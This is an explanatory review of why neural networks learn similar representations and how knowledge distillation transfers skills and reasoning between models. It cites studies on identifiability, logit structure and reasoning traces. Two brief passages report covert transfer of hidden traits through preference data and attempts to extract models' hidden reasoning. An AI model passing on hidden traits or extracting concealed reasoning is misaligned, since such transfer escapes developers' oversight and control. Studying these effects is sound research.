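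BabyLM's text also splits into 37% more tokens, so its models normally trained for longer. When the researchers equalised the number of training steps for four kinds of model, BabyLM kept its lead in grammar in all four, and *Britannica* kept its lead in tracking in three. The tracking results are less reliable because they varied widely with the random seed, and some BabyLM models scored about 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing. A preference for certain wrong endings may explain part of that gap.

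The study shows that a shared architecture and objective don't guarantee the same skills. The shared-statistics explanation predicts this, but the result is also consistent with shared thinking, because learning to track objects would be of little use to a model trained mostly on nine-word snippets. Vaira and colleagues didn't compare the models' representations or which questions each model got wrong.

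The models trained on different languages had no training sentences in common, yet their representations of sentences with the same meaning were substantially alike. The likeness may therefore depend more on what a text describes than on its exact words. This result is still compatible with both shared statistics and shared thinking, since texts in any language tend to mention thunder and lightning together.

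### When identical outputs require similar representations

Mathematics can show how much likeness follows from giving the same answers. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models of this form:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σᵥ exp(f(x) · g(v))

Here f(x) is the model's last-layer vector for the text x, and g(y) is a vector for the token y. Their inner product is the token's logit. Most language models fit this description.

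Taking the ratio of two tokens' probabilities removes the sum:

log( p(a | x) / p(b | x) ) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b))

If two models give identical probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same in both. Each pair of tokens fixes f(x) in one direction. If the vectors have M entries, M pairs fix it completely, as long as the M differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent in both models. This is the diversity condition, and it requires at least M + 1 tokens. Put those differences in the columns of a matrix L₁ for the first model and L₂ for the second. Then:

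L₂ᵀ f₂(x) = L₁ᵀ f₁(x), so f₂(x) = (L₂ᵀ)⁻¹ L₁ᵀ f₁(x)

The same matrix works for every text, so the two representations match up to a linear map.

A case with M = 2 and three tokens shows what this allows. The first model gives "sun" the vector (0, 0), "rain" (1, 0) and "snow" (0, 1). The second gives them (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Three prompts then have these vectors and logits:

| Prompt | First model | Second model | Logits for sun, rain, snow in both |
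|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 2 |
| C | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0, 2, 0 |

The map from (s, t) to (s − t/2, t/2) converts each vector in the first model to its counterpart in the second. After prompt B, both models give "sun" 9%, "rain" 24% and "snow" 67%. But in the first model, A is 2.24 from B and 2 from C, so its nearest neighbour is C. In the second, A is 1 from B and 2 from C, so its nearest neighbour is B. Even identical outputs therefore don't guarantee high nearest-neighbour overlap, because a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others.

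Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2,000 sentences. The models' vectors were closer to being linear maps of one another in the last layer than in three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which applies only to the last layer's vectors and not to how the earlier layers produce them.

### When nearly identical outputs don't

Real models never have exactly the same outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their representations.

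Four words in two dimensions are enough to see why. Let both models place their word vectors at equal angles around a circle, at a distance ρ from the centre. In the first model the order is cat, dog, bus, train. In the second, "dog" and "bus" swap places. A prompt that calls for a given word has a vector of length 1 pointing towards it:

| Word | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
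| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| bus | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| train | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

No linear map can turn the first arrangement into the second. A linear map that keeps (1, 0) fixed must also keep (−1, 0) fixed, but "bus" has to move.

Both models nevertheless give the right word the same high probability. With ρ = 3, that probability is about 91% and the KL divergence between the models is 0.13. With ρ = 10, it is 99.99% and the divergence is 0.0005. The models differ in the probabilities they give the unlikely words. After a prompt that calls for "cat", the first model gives "dog" a higher probability than "bus", and the second does the reverse. As ρ grows, those probabilities become too small to affect the divergence much.

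In a construction of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the representations, after the best linear transformations, stayed at or below 0.001. They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one, pictures of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses, though the two classifiers performed almost equally well. This example is less striking than the theorem because the classifiers' outputs were far from identical, with a divergence of about 1.1. In a separate experiment, wider networks learned more similar representations.

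Matching logits gives a stronger guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models' logits are close enough, their last-layer representations are nearly linear maps of each other. In the example with four words, the squared distance between the logits is 2ρ², which rises from 18 to 200 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

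A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if every token has a probability of at least τ in both models:

squared logit distance ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee almost useless for language models.

The 2026 study found the same problem in trained networks. Students that learned to classify pictures of birds by minimising KL divergence matched their teacher's accuracy. But a linear probe on these students did only slightly better than chance at identifying details such as crest colour, which the teacher represented clearly. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept much more of this information.

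### How free the hidden layers are

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how much a network's inner layer can vary without changing what the network does. They studied networks that multiply an input x by one matrix of weights and then by another. For any invertible matrix Q:

W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

The first layer can therefore stretch or rotate its representation as long as the second layer undoes the change. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged a network's representations in the shape of an elephant without affecting its outputs. They also made the activations of a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits form a picture of two elephants, while its answers to the training images stayed the same. Conversely, networks with the same representation can compute different things if their later layers use it differently.

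This exposes a gap in the argument that many tasks leave few solutions. Even if the tasks determine every output, the hidden layers may still differ. Braun and colleagues proved that the hidden layers of their linear networks can differ even when the networks perform well on new data or resist noise in their inputs.

Resistance to noise in the weights makes networks represent inputs alike. For example, a network that must multiply its input by 4 could use the weights 2 and 2, or 8 and 0.5. If every weight is 0.1 too high, the first pair gives 2.1 × 2.1 = 4.41 and the second gives 8.1 × 0.6 = 4.86, so the balanced pair is less sensitive to the error. In larger networks, the least sensitive solutions all have the same similarities between inputs, so their representations differ only by a rotation or reflection.

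Two models' agreement on answers isn't enough to explain why their representations are similar. Something in training must also favour particular solutions, and penalties on large weights are one candidate. This supports Huh and colleagues' argument from simplicity more than their argument from the number of tasks. It also means that the similarity is evidence about how models learn.

### A common algorithm from common statistics

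The best argument for shared statistics is that they explain most of the known likeness between models with few assumptions. Models learn from overlapping text, and they agree more about common words than rare ones. Training them on the same examples makes them more alike, and changing the text changes what they are good at. Two models could show all of these effects without following the same procedure.

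The best argument for shared thinking is that predicting text well may require a model of what the text describes. There are about 810 billion addition problems with two six-digit numbers, far more than any collection of text spells out, so a model that reliably predicts the answers must have some way of calculating them. Similarly, a model can't reliably predict what is in a box at the end of a story without keeping track of what the characters put there. If only a few procedures work for such tasks, good models should end up with similar ones. Consistent with this, models' representations were more alike on the mathematics problems that most of them solved.

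Huh and colleagues report that language models whose representations were more like those of a vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But larger models tend to improve at everything, so this correlation doesn't show that the likeness contributes to the reasoning. Even if a task requires some procedure, different models might use different ones. To add two numbers, one model might work from right to left, while another estimates the total and works out the last digit separately.

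The likeness can be both shared statistics and shared thinking, as the small networks that learned to add and take remainders show. They had only statistics to learn from, in the form of example sums and their answers. According to the most recent accounts, those statistics led them to learn a common algorithm.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that different kinds of language model, including transformers and networks without attention, represent numbers with components that repeat at regular intervals. For example, a component that repeats every ten numbers could help a model track the last digit. The paper attributes this pattern to shared training data and to the way models split numbers into tokens, and compares it to the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and octopuses.

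However, a simple probe could read off a number's remainder in some models but did much worse in others with a similar pattern. *Convergent Evolution* proves that the repeating components are necessary for such a probe to work but not sufficient. Other variation in the vectors may obscure them in the models where the probe did worse. Shared statistics can therefore give two models the same pattern without ensuring that both can use it in an algorithm.

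To determine whether two particular models share an algorithm, researchers would need an experiment like the one with the Eiffel Tower, using problems whose answers neither model could have memorised. They would find an intermediate quantity in one model, such as the carried digit in a long addition, and look for its counterpart in the other. If changing that digit inside each model changes its answer as the arithmetic predicts, the models share that step, even if they learned it from the same text.

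## Why can one model learn from another's outputs?

In distillation, a student model trains only on its teacher's outputs, without access to the steps behind them, yet it can learn a great deal. In the handwriting test by Hinton and colleagues, distillation roughly halved the small network's errors. This works partly because a probability distribution contains more information than a single right answer.

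### What a distribution adds to a single word

Suppose a text begins "The coffee was too". A teacher gives "hot" a probability of 0.7, "bitter" 0.25 and "cold" 0.05, while a student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With cross-entropy as the loss, a training step pushes each of the student's logits up or down in proportion to a simple difference:

push on a token = target probability − student's probability

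If the target is a single word, its probability is 1 and the others are 0. The pushes are then:

| Target | hot | bitter | cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hot" alone | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| "bitter" alone | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| "cold" alone | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.80 |
| Teacher's distribution | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Training on text that contains only "hot" pushes the student's probability for "bitter" down harder than its probability for "cold", even though "bitter" is a much better alternative. Training on the teacher's distribution instead pushes "cold" down three times as hard as "bitter".

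Single words sampled from the teacher give the same push on average as its full distribution. For "bitter", that average is 0.25 × 0.70 − 0.75 × 0.30 = −0.05. But any one word is a noisy estimate of the average. Estimating the 25% for "bitter" with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take 75 samples, and most long passages occur only once, so they supply one sample each. Single words also keep pushing a student that already matches its teacher, while the full distribution gives it no push.

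The drawback is that the teacher's probabilities may be wrong. Fang and colleagues describe work by Menon and colleagues, who found that soft targets have lower variance but add some bias. If people actually write "hot" 50% of the time, "bitter" 40% and "cold" 10%, the teacher's squared error, summed over the three words, is 0.065. The expected squared error of a single sampled word is 0.58, so the teacher is still a much better guide than one word. But averaging over n sampled words reduces the expected error to 0.58/n, which is lower than the teacher's once n reaches nine.

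A teacher should therefore help most when data are scarce, and the accuracy of its probabilities matters more than how often its top answer is right. This fits *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which finds that distillation from a fixed teacher does not improve the scaling law, the formula for how a model's loss falls with more data and parameters.

A student trained on text can also already produce probabilities similar to the teacher's. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a KL divergence of about 10.1 from the coffee teacher. The student in the example has a divergence of only 0.12, because it already gives almost every word no chance of coming next. Distillation only has to adjust the probabilities of the few words that remain.

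Logits fall from the most likely token to the least likely at a similar rate across model families. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) reports fitted slopes between 1.41 and 1.70. However, two models can have the same slope and still rank different tokens first.

### Softer and easier targets

Some of the benefit of distillation may have little to do with what the teacher knows. Fang and colleagues explain that soft targets act partly like label smoothing, which moves some probability from the right answer to the others so that a model doesn't become overconfident.

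Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested this by replacing the teacher with a target that gave every class the same probability. This target contains no information about the input. The student still trained on the true labels as well. The table gives the best average accuracy for each method, in per cent:

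| Task | Ordinary training | Distillation | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| Photographs | 64.0 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Spoken commands | 87.0 | 88.7 | 89.2 |

The uniform target did best on all three. These teachers had the same design and starting weights as their students, so their outputs may have added little information beyond the labels.

In language models, the content of the teacher's outputs seems to matter more. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, added random noise to teachers' logits. A little noise did little harm, but heavy noise cut one student's mathematics accuracy from about 56% to 6%. This is a harsher test than the uniform target, since heavy noise can favour wrong tokens.

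A teacher can also make the student's task easier by leaving out part of the data. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, illustrate this with points in eight separate clusters and a student that can represent only a single cloud. When trained directly on the points, the student centred its cloud on the empty space between the clusters. The researchers then trained a student on samples from a teacher that had four clouds and drew almost entirely from the largest. This student's cloud covered only a small group of the real clusters.

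Quality, measured as the average log-probability of the student's samples under the true distribution, rose from −20.26 to −0.70. Coverage, the average log-probability the student gave to real points, fell from −2.64 to −42.45. Cha and Cho found the same trade-off when they distilled a 360-million-parameter language model into one with 135 million. A small student may therefore write better text partly because its outputs are less varied.

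### How some outputs determine others

A teacher's scores on a few inputs can also reveal its answers on inputs the student has never trained on. For example, suppose a teacher calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "yes" if the result is positive. Its score is 3 for the input (1, 0) and −2 for (0, 1). A student that sees only the answers "yes" and "no" can't tell what the teacher would answer for (1, 1). But the scores show that w₁ is 3 and w₂ is −2, so the score for (1, 1) is 1 and the answer is "yes".

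One model can learn from another's outputs even when the answers follow no rule. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) randomly assigned one of three labels to each of a set of random points and trained a teacher until it had memorised them all. They then trained students on 60% of the points. On the other 40%, students trained on the teacher's probabilities were right about 50% of the time, compared with about 30% for students trained on the labels alone, which is roughly the rate expected from guessing.

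The effect was stronger in small transformers that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped one teacher after it had memorised its training sums but before it had learned the general rule. A student trained on enough of the teacher's probabilities got all the memorised sums left out of its own training right. It did as badly as the teacher on sums the teacher hadn't memorised. These results depended on a high temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities were so close to single answers that it made no difference which teacher the student had.

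A large language model is far more complicated than these examples, but its outputs are related too. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arrange them in a matrix. Each row stands for a history h, which is a piece of text such as a prompt. Each column stands for a future f, a piece of text that could follow, together with a possible next token z. The entry is:

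L(h; f, z) = log P(z | h followed by f) − the average of this log-probability over all tokens

A row therefore records how the model would continue one prompt in many different circumstances. The matrix has rank d if d rows are enough to build all the others as weighted sums. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) calls these d rows a basis. In a classic example of such a sum, the word vector for "king" is roughly the vector for "queen" plus the vector for "boy" minus the vector for "girl".

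Real models only approximately fit this description. Golowich and colleagues built matrices with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They measured the singular values, which give the sizes of a matrix's successive components. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^α, with α about 0.536 for the model OLMo-7B and about 0.374 for an untrained model. If α is above 0.5, a fixed number of components can approximate the matrix to a given relative accuracy, however large the matrix grows, but if α is below 0.5, the number needed grows with the matrix.

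The fixed number could still be very large, because 0.536 is close to the threshold. If the same pattern continued indefinitely, halving the remaining squared error would take about 15,000 times as many components. So "low rank" here means low relative to the size of the matrix.

The structure was strong enough for the researchers to continue a prompt using the model's outputs on nonsense:

1. They took 40,000 short passages from Wikipedia as histories and 10,000 as futures, then shuffled the tokens within each set so that the passages made no sense.
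2. They ran the model on the target prompt followed by the nonsense futures. They then looked for weights that would make a weighted sum of the nonsense histories' rows match the target's row.
3. They ran the model on each nonsense history followed by the continuation so far, added up the resulting logits using those weights, and sampled the next token.
4. They repeated the third step until they had 15 tokens.

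For a prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma, one continuation mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa, a city in that state. Many continuations were awkward, but most reflected the prompt. The next-token distributions were closer to the model's own than an earlier checkpoint's were. The model processed the target prompt in the second step, so what it contributed to the continuation came through the weights.

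Different models share much of this structure. Golowich and colleagues compared OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models and found that every pair of trained models shared far more of these relationships between prompts than chance would produce, even though Mamba does not use attention. If a student already shares many of these relationships with its teacher, training it on some prompts could also bring it closer to the teacher on others. The researchers expect that weights calculated with one model could be used to generate text with another, but they did not test this.

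Access to logits can make learning provably much easier. If a model's matrix has exactly low rank, an algorithm with access to the model's logits for any prompt can efficiently learn a close copy. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, learning from sampled text alone can be computationally infeasible in the worst case. Ordinary distillation uses a different algorithm, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

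### Long-context ability from short texts

A model's outputs can pass on things that aren't visible in the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that specially selected preference data can pass hidden traits even to unrelated student models. Outputs may also pass on the ability to find information in very long texts.

Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, distilled Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, into a student with 1.1 billion. The student trained first on 100 billion tokens in windows of 2,048 tokens, then on another 10 billion in windows of 128,000. The researchers filled each of the longer windows with unrelated short documents, half of them under about 470 words, and masked attention between documents, so the student never had to use information from far away. A second student trained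 on the same text without a teacher.

Neither student could find information in long texts after the first stage. After the second, the distilled student did better than the other on two tests of this ability, with each of three position settings.

Huber and colleagues tried to explain the difference by looking for traces of position in the teacher's probabilities. Both models represent a token's position by rotating vectors inside the attention mechanism by an angle that depends on that position. The researchers gave the teacher the same passage 64 times in a row. The ten most likely next tokens stayed much the same from copy to copy, but their probabilities and order shifted. A student that matched those probabilities might learn something about positions far beyond the length of any document.

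Rotation doesn't fully explain this. It makes attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them, which is the same wherever their document sits in the window. If attention stays within one document, rotation shouldn't make the output change when the document moves. The shifts could instead come from rounding errors, for example, or from attention to earlier copies of the passage.

Distillation also lowered the training loss, so the distilled student may simply have been a better model. Huber and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest trying a teacher that can't handle long texts. If its students did just as well, traces of position in the teacher's outputs would not explain the result.

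### Does a student need to resemble its teacher first?

Huber and colleagues started their student model from random weights, so it had learned nothing before distillation, although it shared a vocabulary and much of its design with its teacher. Distillation can therefore work even when the two models have learned nothing in common beforehand.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) gives clearer evidence because it compares each distilled student with one that trained on the same text without a teacher. The students had 0.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and trained from random weights on 50 billion tokens. The distillation loss measured both how well a student predicted the actual next token and how closely it matched the teacher's distribution.

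In one case, the teacher had the same design and size as the student and had trained on the same amount of text, but with a different random seed. Distillation still improved the student's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 1.0% on text like its training data and by 3.5% on other text, and raised its accuracy on a range of tests by 1.5%. We would expect this if a teacher's distribution over next words is a less noisy target than a single word.

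Even a smaller teacher with less training raised a student's test accuracy by 1.3%, although it made the student slightly worse at predicting text. Stronger teachers did not always produce better students.

Prior likeness can explain why some students need so little training. Ramesh and colleagues distilled mathematical skills into pretrained students with about 10,000 examples of at most 256 tokens each. The students went through the set four times, for a total of about 10 million tokens at most. Lu and Liu's students trained on about 5,000 times as many tokens. Ramesh and colleagues also left the students' original weights unchanged and trained only small add-on matrices. A student with random weights could hardly learn English from so little text, let alone how to solve problems written in it.

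These students learned quickly because they could already read the problems and write plausible solutions. But pretraining makes a student both more capable and more like its teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how much the likeness itself sped up learning.

### Improving without copying

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that students that matched their teachers more closely didn't always do better on new data. If distillation worked by copying, the closest matches should have improved most. The students' predictions also differed substantially from their teachers', even when the students were large enough to match them exactly. One major reason was that training failed to find the matching solution.

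Ramesh and colleagues found something similar when they tested language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation improved the smallest Qwen model by 10.4% in mathematics and 7.8% in common-sense reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by only 0.2% and 1.9%.

How often students gave the same final answers as their teachers had no significant relationship with their performance on four of the six mathematics tests. On the other two, students that agreed more did worse. Shared wording in the written solutions didn't predict performance either.

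These correlations combine students of different sizes, and size strongly affected how much a student gained, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of copying. Agreement was also sometimes high, reaching 94.5% on one arithmetic test. The results are better evidence that students can gain without copying closely than that close copying doesn't help.

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how much of a student's agreement with its teacher is caused by distillation. On images of house numbers, a network trained without the teacher disagreed with it 4.5% of the time, and a distilled network 4.2%. Distillation had a larger effect on photographs when the teacher had trained on randomly altered images, reducing disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6%.

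Much of that extra agreement was on the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was wrong, distilled students gave the same answer about 12 percentage points more often than the closest comparison networks did. The increase was much smaller when the teacher was right, probably because students can learn the right answers from the true labels but can learn the teacher's particular mistakes only from its outputs. Distillation can therefore make two models' errors more alike without making the student much more accurate.

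Copying a teacher may matter more when the student has little other data to learn from. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that, on small datasets, students that match their teachers more closely gain more from distillation, though none match perfectly. When labelled examples are few, even an imperfect teacher can supply information that the student can't get elsewhere.

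## What does a student take from its teacher's written reasoning?

A student trained on its teacher's written reasoning could learn three things. It could learn the facts, calculations and answers in the solutions. It could learn their form, such as long answers full of "Wait" and "Let me check". Or it could learn to rely on a way of working it could already partly produce, such as trying several approaches and checking the results.

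It can be hard to tell from a student's writing whether it has learned its teacher's method or copied only the form. Suppose a student adds 17 and 5, then writes "Wait, let me check." A student that has copied only the form will write this whether its answer was 22 or 13, and then repeat that answer, while one that has learned the method will usually correct 13 to 22.

### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

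A model needs few examples to start reasoning at length. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which normally answers directly, on about 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Training small add-on matrices, with fewer than 5% of the parameters, worked about as well as training the whole model. Earlier studies had found that training such matrices is a poor way to teach a model new knowledge, so the researchers suspect that the student mainly learned a pattern of reasoning.

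To find out which part of the text mattered, they took 4,618 correct mathematics solutions by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged them in different ways. They then trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, and how much of the gain from undamaged text each student kept:

| Training text | Accuracy (%) | Share of gain kept |
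|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | – |
| Undamaged solutions | 66.3 | 100% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 73% |
| All words like "Wait" removed | 63.0 | 72% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | 64% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | none |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 16% |
| All exploratory steps deleted | 49.5 | none |
| All steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 44.5 | none |

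The paper gives the untrained model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%, a figure that also appears elsewhere in the paper.

Training on wrong answers lowered the student's score by only 3.2 percentage points, though that is about a quarter of what it had gained. Even this loss may be partly chance, since AIME has 30 problems and one problem changes the average across the four tests by 0.8 points. Removing a fifth of the words like "Wait" also seemed to do slightly more harm than removing all of them, which suggests that small differences may be chance. Shuffling the steps lowered the score by about 10 points, which is too much to dismiss as chance.

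A student can copy the form of its teacher's reasoning without becoming much more accurate. More than 92% of the responses from the student trained on shuffled steps began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Another student, trained on solutions with two-thirds of their steps missing, used such words 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy hardly changed.

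The results from Li, Cao and colleagues fit the conclusion that a student can learn from reasoning with many local errors if each step still responds to the one before it. Their own conclusion is broader: that structure matters and content doesn't. But structure and content can't be fully separated, because whether one step follows from another depends on what both steps contain. A solution with a wrong final answer can also include many correct steps.

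When the researchers deleted every exploratory step from the teacher's reasoning and trained the student on only the clean step-by-step solution that followed, the student did worse than before training.

OpenAI describes a related comparison in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). According to O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), the researchers trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, using either the teacher's exact reasoning or high-level summaries of it. After fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, the students trained on the exact reasoning did better, though O’Shei doesn't report by how much.

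A summary can keep the main ideas of a solution while dropping the false starts and checks, so the result is consistent with the finding that deleting exploratory steps does damage. But exact reasoning also contains more of the solution's detail, and this comparison can't show whether that detail or the false starts and checks helped. OpenAI cites the result as a reason to hide its models' reasoning. In its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

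### Imitating the style of reasoning

If form is what matters, a teacher that isn't a reasoning model should be able to provide reasoning in that form. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) studied 17,000 successful solutions by a reasoning model and looked for "pivots", phrases that mark a change of direction. They sorted pivots into four kinds: noticing a mistake ("Wait"), checking ("Let me check"), trying something else ("What if") and drawing ideas together ("Now I see how"). About 96% of the solutions used at least three kinds.

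They then wrote a prompt telling GPT-4o, which normally answers directly, to work in stages and use these pivots. One set of students trained on about 18,000 of GPT-4o's imitations, and another on the same number of solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Both collections included only solutions with correct answers. A third set of students trained on imitations that led to wrong answers, and a fourth on questions and answers with no reasoning at all. The table gives each student's average accuracy, in per cent, on two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

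| Student | Before training | R1's reasoning | Imitation | Imitation, wrong answers | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.1 | 41.0 | 36.7 | 28.9 | 24.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 30.5 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 37.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 47.5 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 52.7 | 49.5 |

Training on the imitations produced between 73% and 91% of the gain from training on R1's reasoning. The Qwen student scored 46.7% on AIME, while GPT-4o scored 16.7% with the same prompt. The training text was better than GPT-4o's usual work, because GPT-4o had up to five attempts at each problem and the researchers kept only a correct one. Still, such a large difference suggests that the student drew on abilities it already had.

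Even the solutions with wrong answers contain correct reasoning up to the answer, so Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. The comparison with bare answers doesn't isolate the effect of style either, because it removes the length and content of the reasoning along with the pivots. A better comparison would use solutions by GPT-4o that are equally long and correct but contain no pivots.

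The two studies changed different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about the importance of words like "Wait". Li, Cao and colleagues removed the words but left most of the reasoning in place, whereas GPT-4o was prompted to include both the words and the checking and backtracking that go with them. The results are compatible if the steps matter more than the words that introduce them.

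Wrong answers also affected the two studies differently. They reduced the gain by about a quarter in one and about 60% in the other, probably because the researchers obtained them in different ways. QwQ's wrong answers came from real failed attempts, in which the conclusion may still have followed from the steps. GPT-4o's imitations had to arrive at wrong answers supplied by another model, GPT-4o-mini, which could break the link between the reasoning and its conclusion. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because both studies used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

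*Shape of Thought* also reports gains from training on reasoning that always ends in a wrong answer. In some of its experiments, models improved more from this text than from solutions annotated by people. One explanation it offers is that text by another model is closer to what the student would write, and so easier to learn.

### What the student could already do

A student that could already partly reason in this way should sometimes solve hard problems before distillation. Li, Cao and colleagues gave undistilled models up to 128 attempts at each olympiad problem in a collection, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. After distillation, a student did about as well in one attempt as it had in 2 to 16 attempts before. Llama 3.1 8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from distillation.

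This suggests that distillation mostly makes occasional successes more reliable. But the comparison is between totals, so it doesn't show that the trained and untrained models solved the same problems.

Self-distillation gives a cleaner test because teacher and student are the same model. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, re-examined a form of on-policy distillation that uses Qwen3 models, which can answer with a "thinking" mode on or off. The student writes a solution with thinking off. The teacher has thinking on and can see a correct solution to the problem.

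The inventors of the method credited the correct solution for much of its success. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this by hiding the solution from the teacher or replacing it with the solution to a different problem. They also tried a teacher with thinking off. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3% on three sets of competition problems with thinking off. After training, its scores were:

| Solution shown to the teacher | Teacher's thinking on | Teacher's thinking off |
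|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| Another problem's | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |

The student improved only when the teacher's thinking was turned on, and it improved most when the teacher was not shown a solution. Across four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, turning on the teacher's thinking raised the student's score by 7.6 to 28.9 percentage points.

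The students had learned to think even with thinking mode off. Those with thinking teachers wrote about three to six times as much as before, and up to 70% of their responses contained a marker that closes a thinking section, although no section was open. Qwen3-8B had scored 63.1% with thinking mode on before any training, so the student recovered only part of an ability the model already had.

Students can still learn solution content. In a second method that Adhinarta and colleagues examined, the teacher receives a successful program and any error messages. Qwen3-8B, distilled from itself this way, improved by about 23 points on the coding problems it trained on but got 2.5 points worse on new ones. It had learned something about particular problems that didn't help it elsewhere. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, which rewarded programs for passing tests, improved the score on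 new problems by 3.7 points.

Self-distillation can't show what a student gains from a stronger teacher, because the teacher has no abilities the student lacks. Olmo 3 7B Instruct, for example, gained 3.6 points from a copy of itself but 13.8 from a related model that was separately trained in long reasoning. To find out what passes from one model to another, researchers need to compare a distilled student with both its teacher and the student before distillation.

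### Tracing sentences to the teacher

Distilled students write like their teachers. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that one of DeepSeek-R1's students uses logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 does. But word counts can't show whether the student would reason like its teacher on a new problem.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, therefore traced individual sentences. They had distilled students solve AIME problems and GPQA questions, then gave each solution to three models: the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled student. For every sentence, they calculated how probable each model found it, given the text so far:

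sentence probability = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the sentence's n tokens. If a model gives a sentence's three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, their product is 0.216, and the sentence's score is the cube root of that, 0.6.

If the teacher, the original student and the distilled student all give a sentence similar probabilities, the sentence is "shared". If the teacher's probability is well above the original student's, it is a "teacher sentence", and if it is well below, a "student sentence". The remaining sentences are "boosted", meaning that the teacher and the original student give them similar probabilities but distillation has changed the student's probability, usually upwards. For example, with a threshold of 0.1, a sentence is a teacher sentence if the teacher gives it a probability of 0.6 and the original student gives it 0.2.

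Teacher and boosted sentences together averaged more than 70% of the output. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start, where the students analysed the question and planned their approach. The students therefore carried their teacher's patterns to new problems, but much of what changed was text to which both models had already assigned similar probabilities.

In two students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, correct solutions contained more teacher sentences and incorrect ones more boosted sentences. In a larger student, LIMO-v2, the later parts of correct solutions contained more boosted sentences than those of incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that smaller models have fewer useful habits for training to bring out. But LIMO-v2 was also trained on only 800 examples, drawn from several teachers, so its size may not explain the difference.

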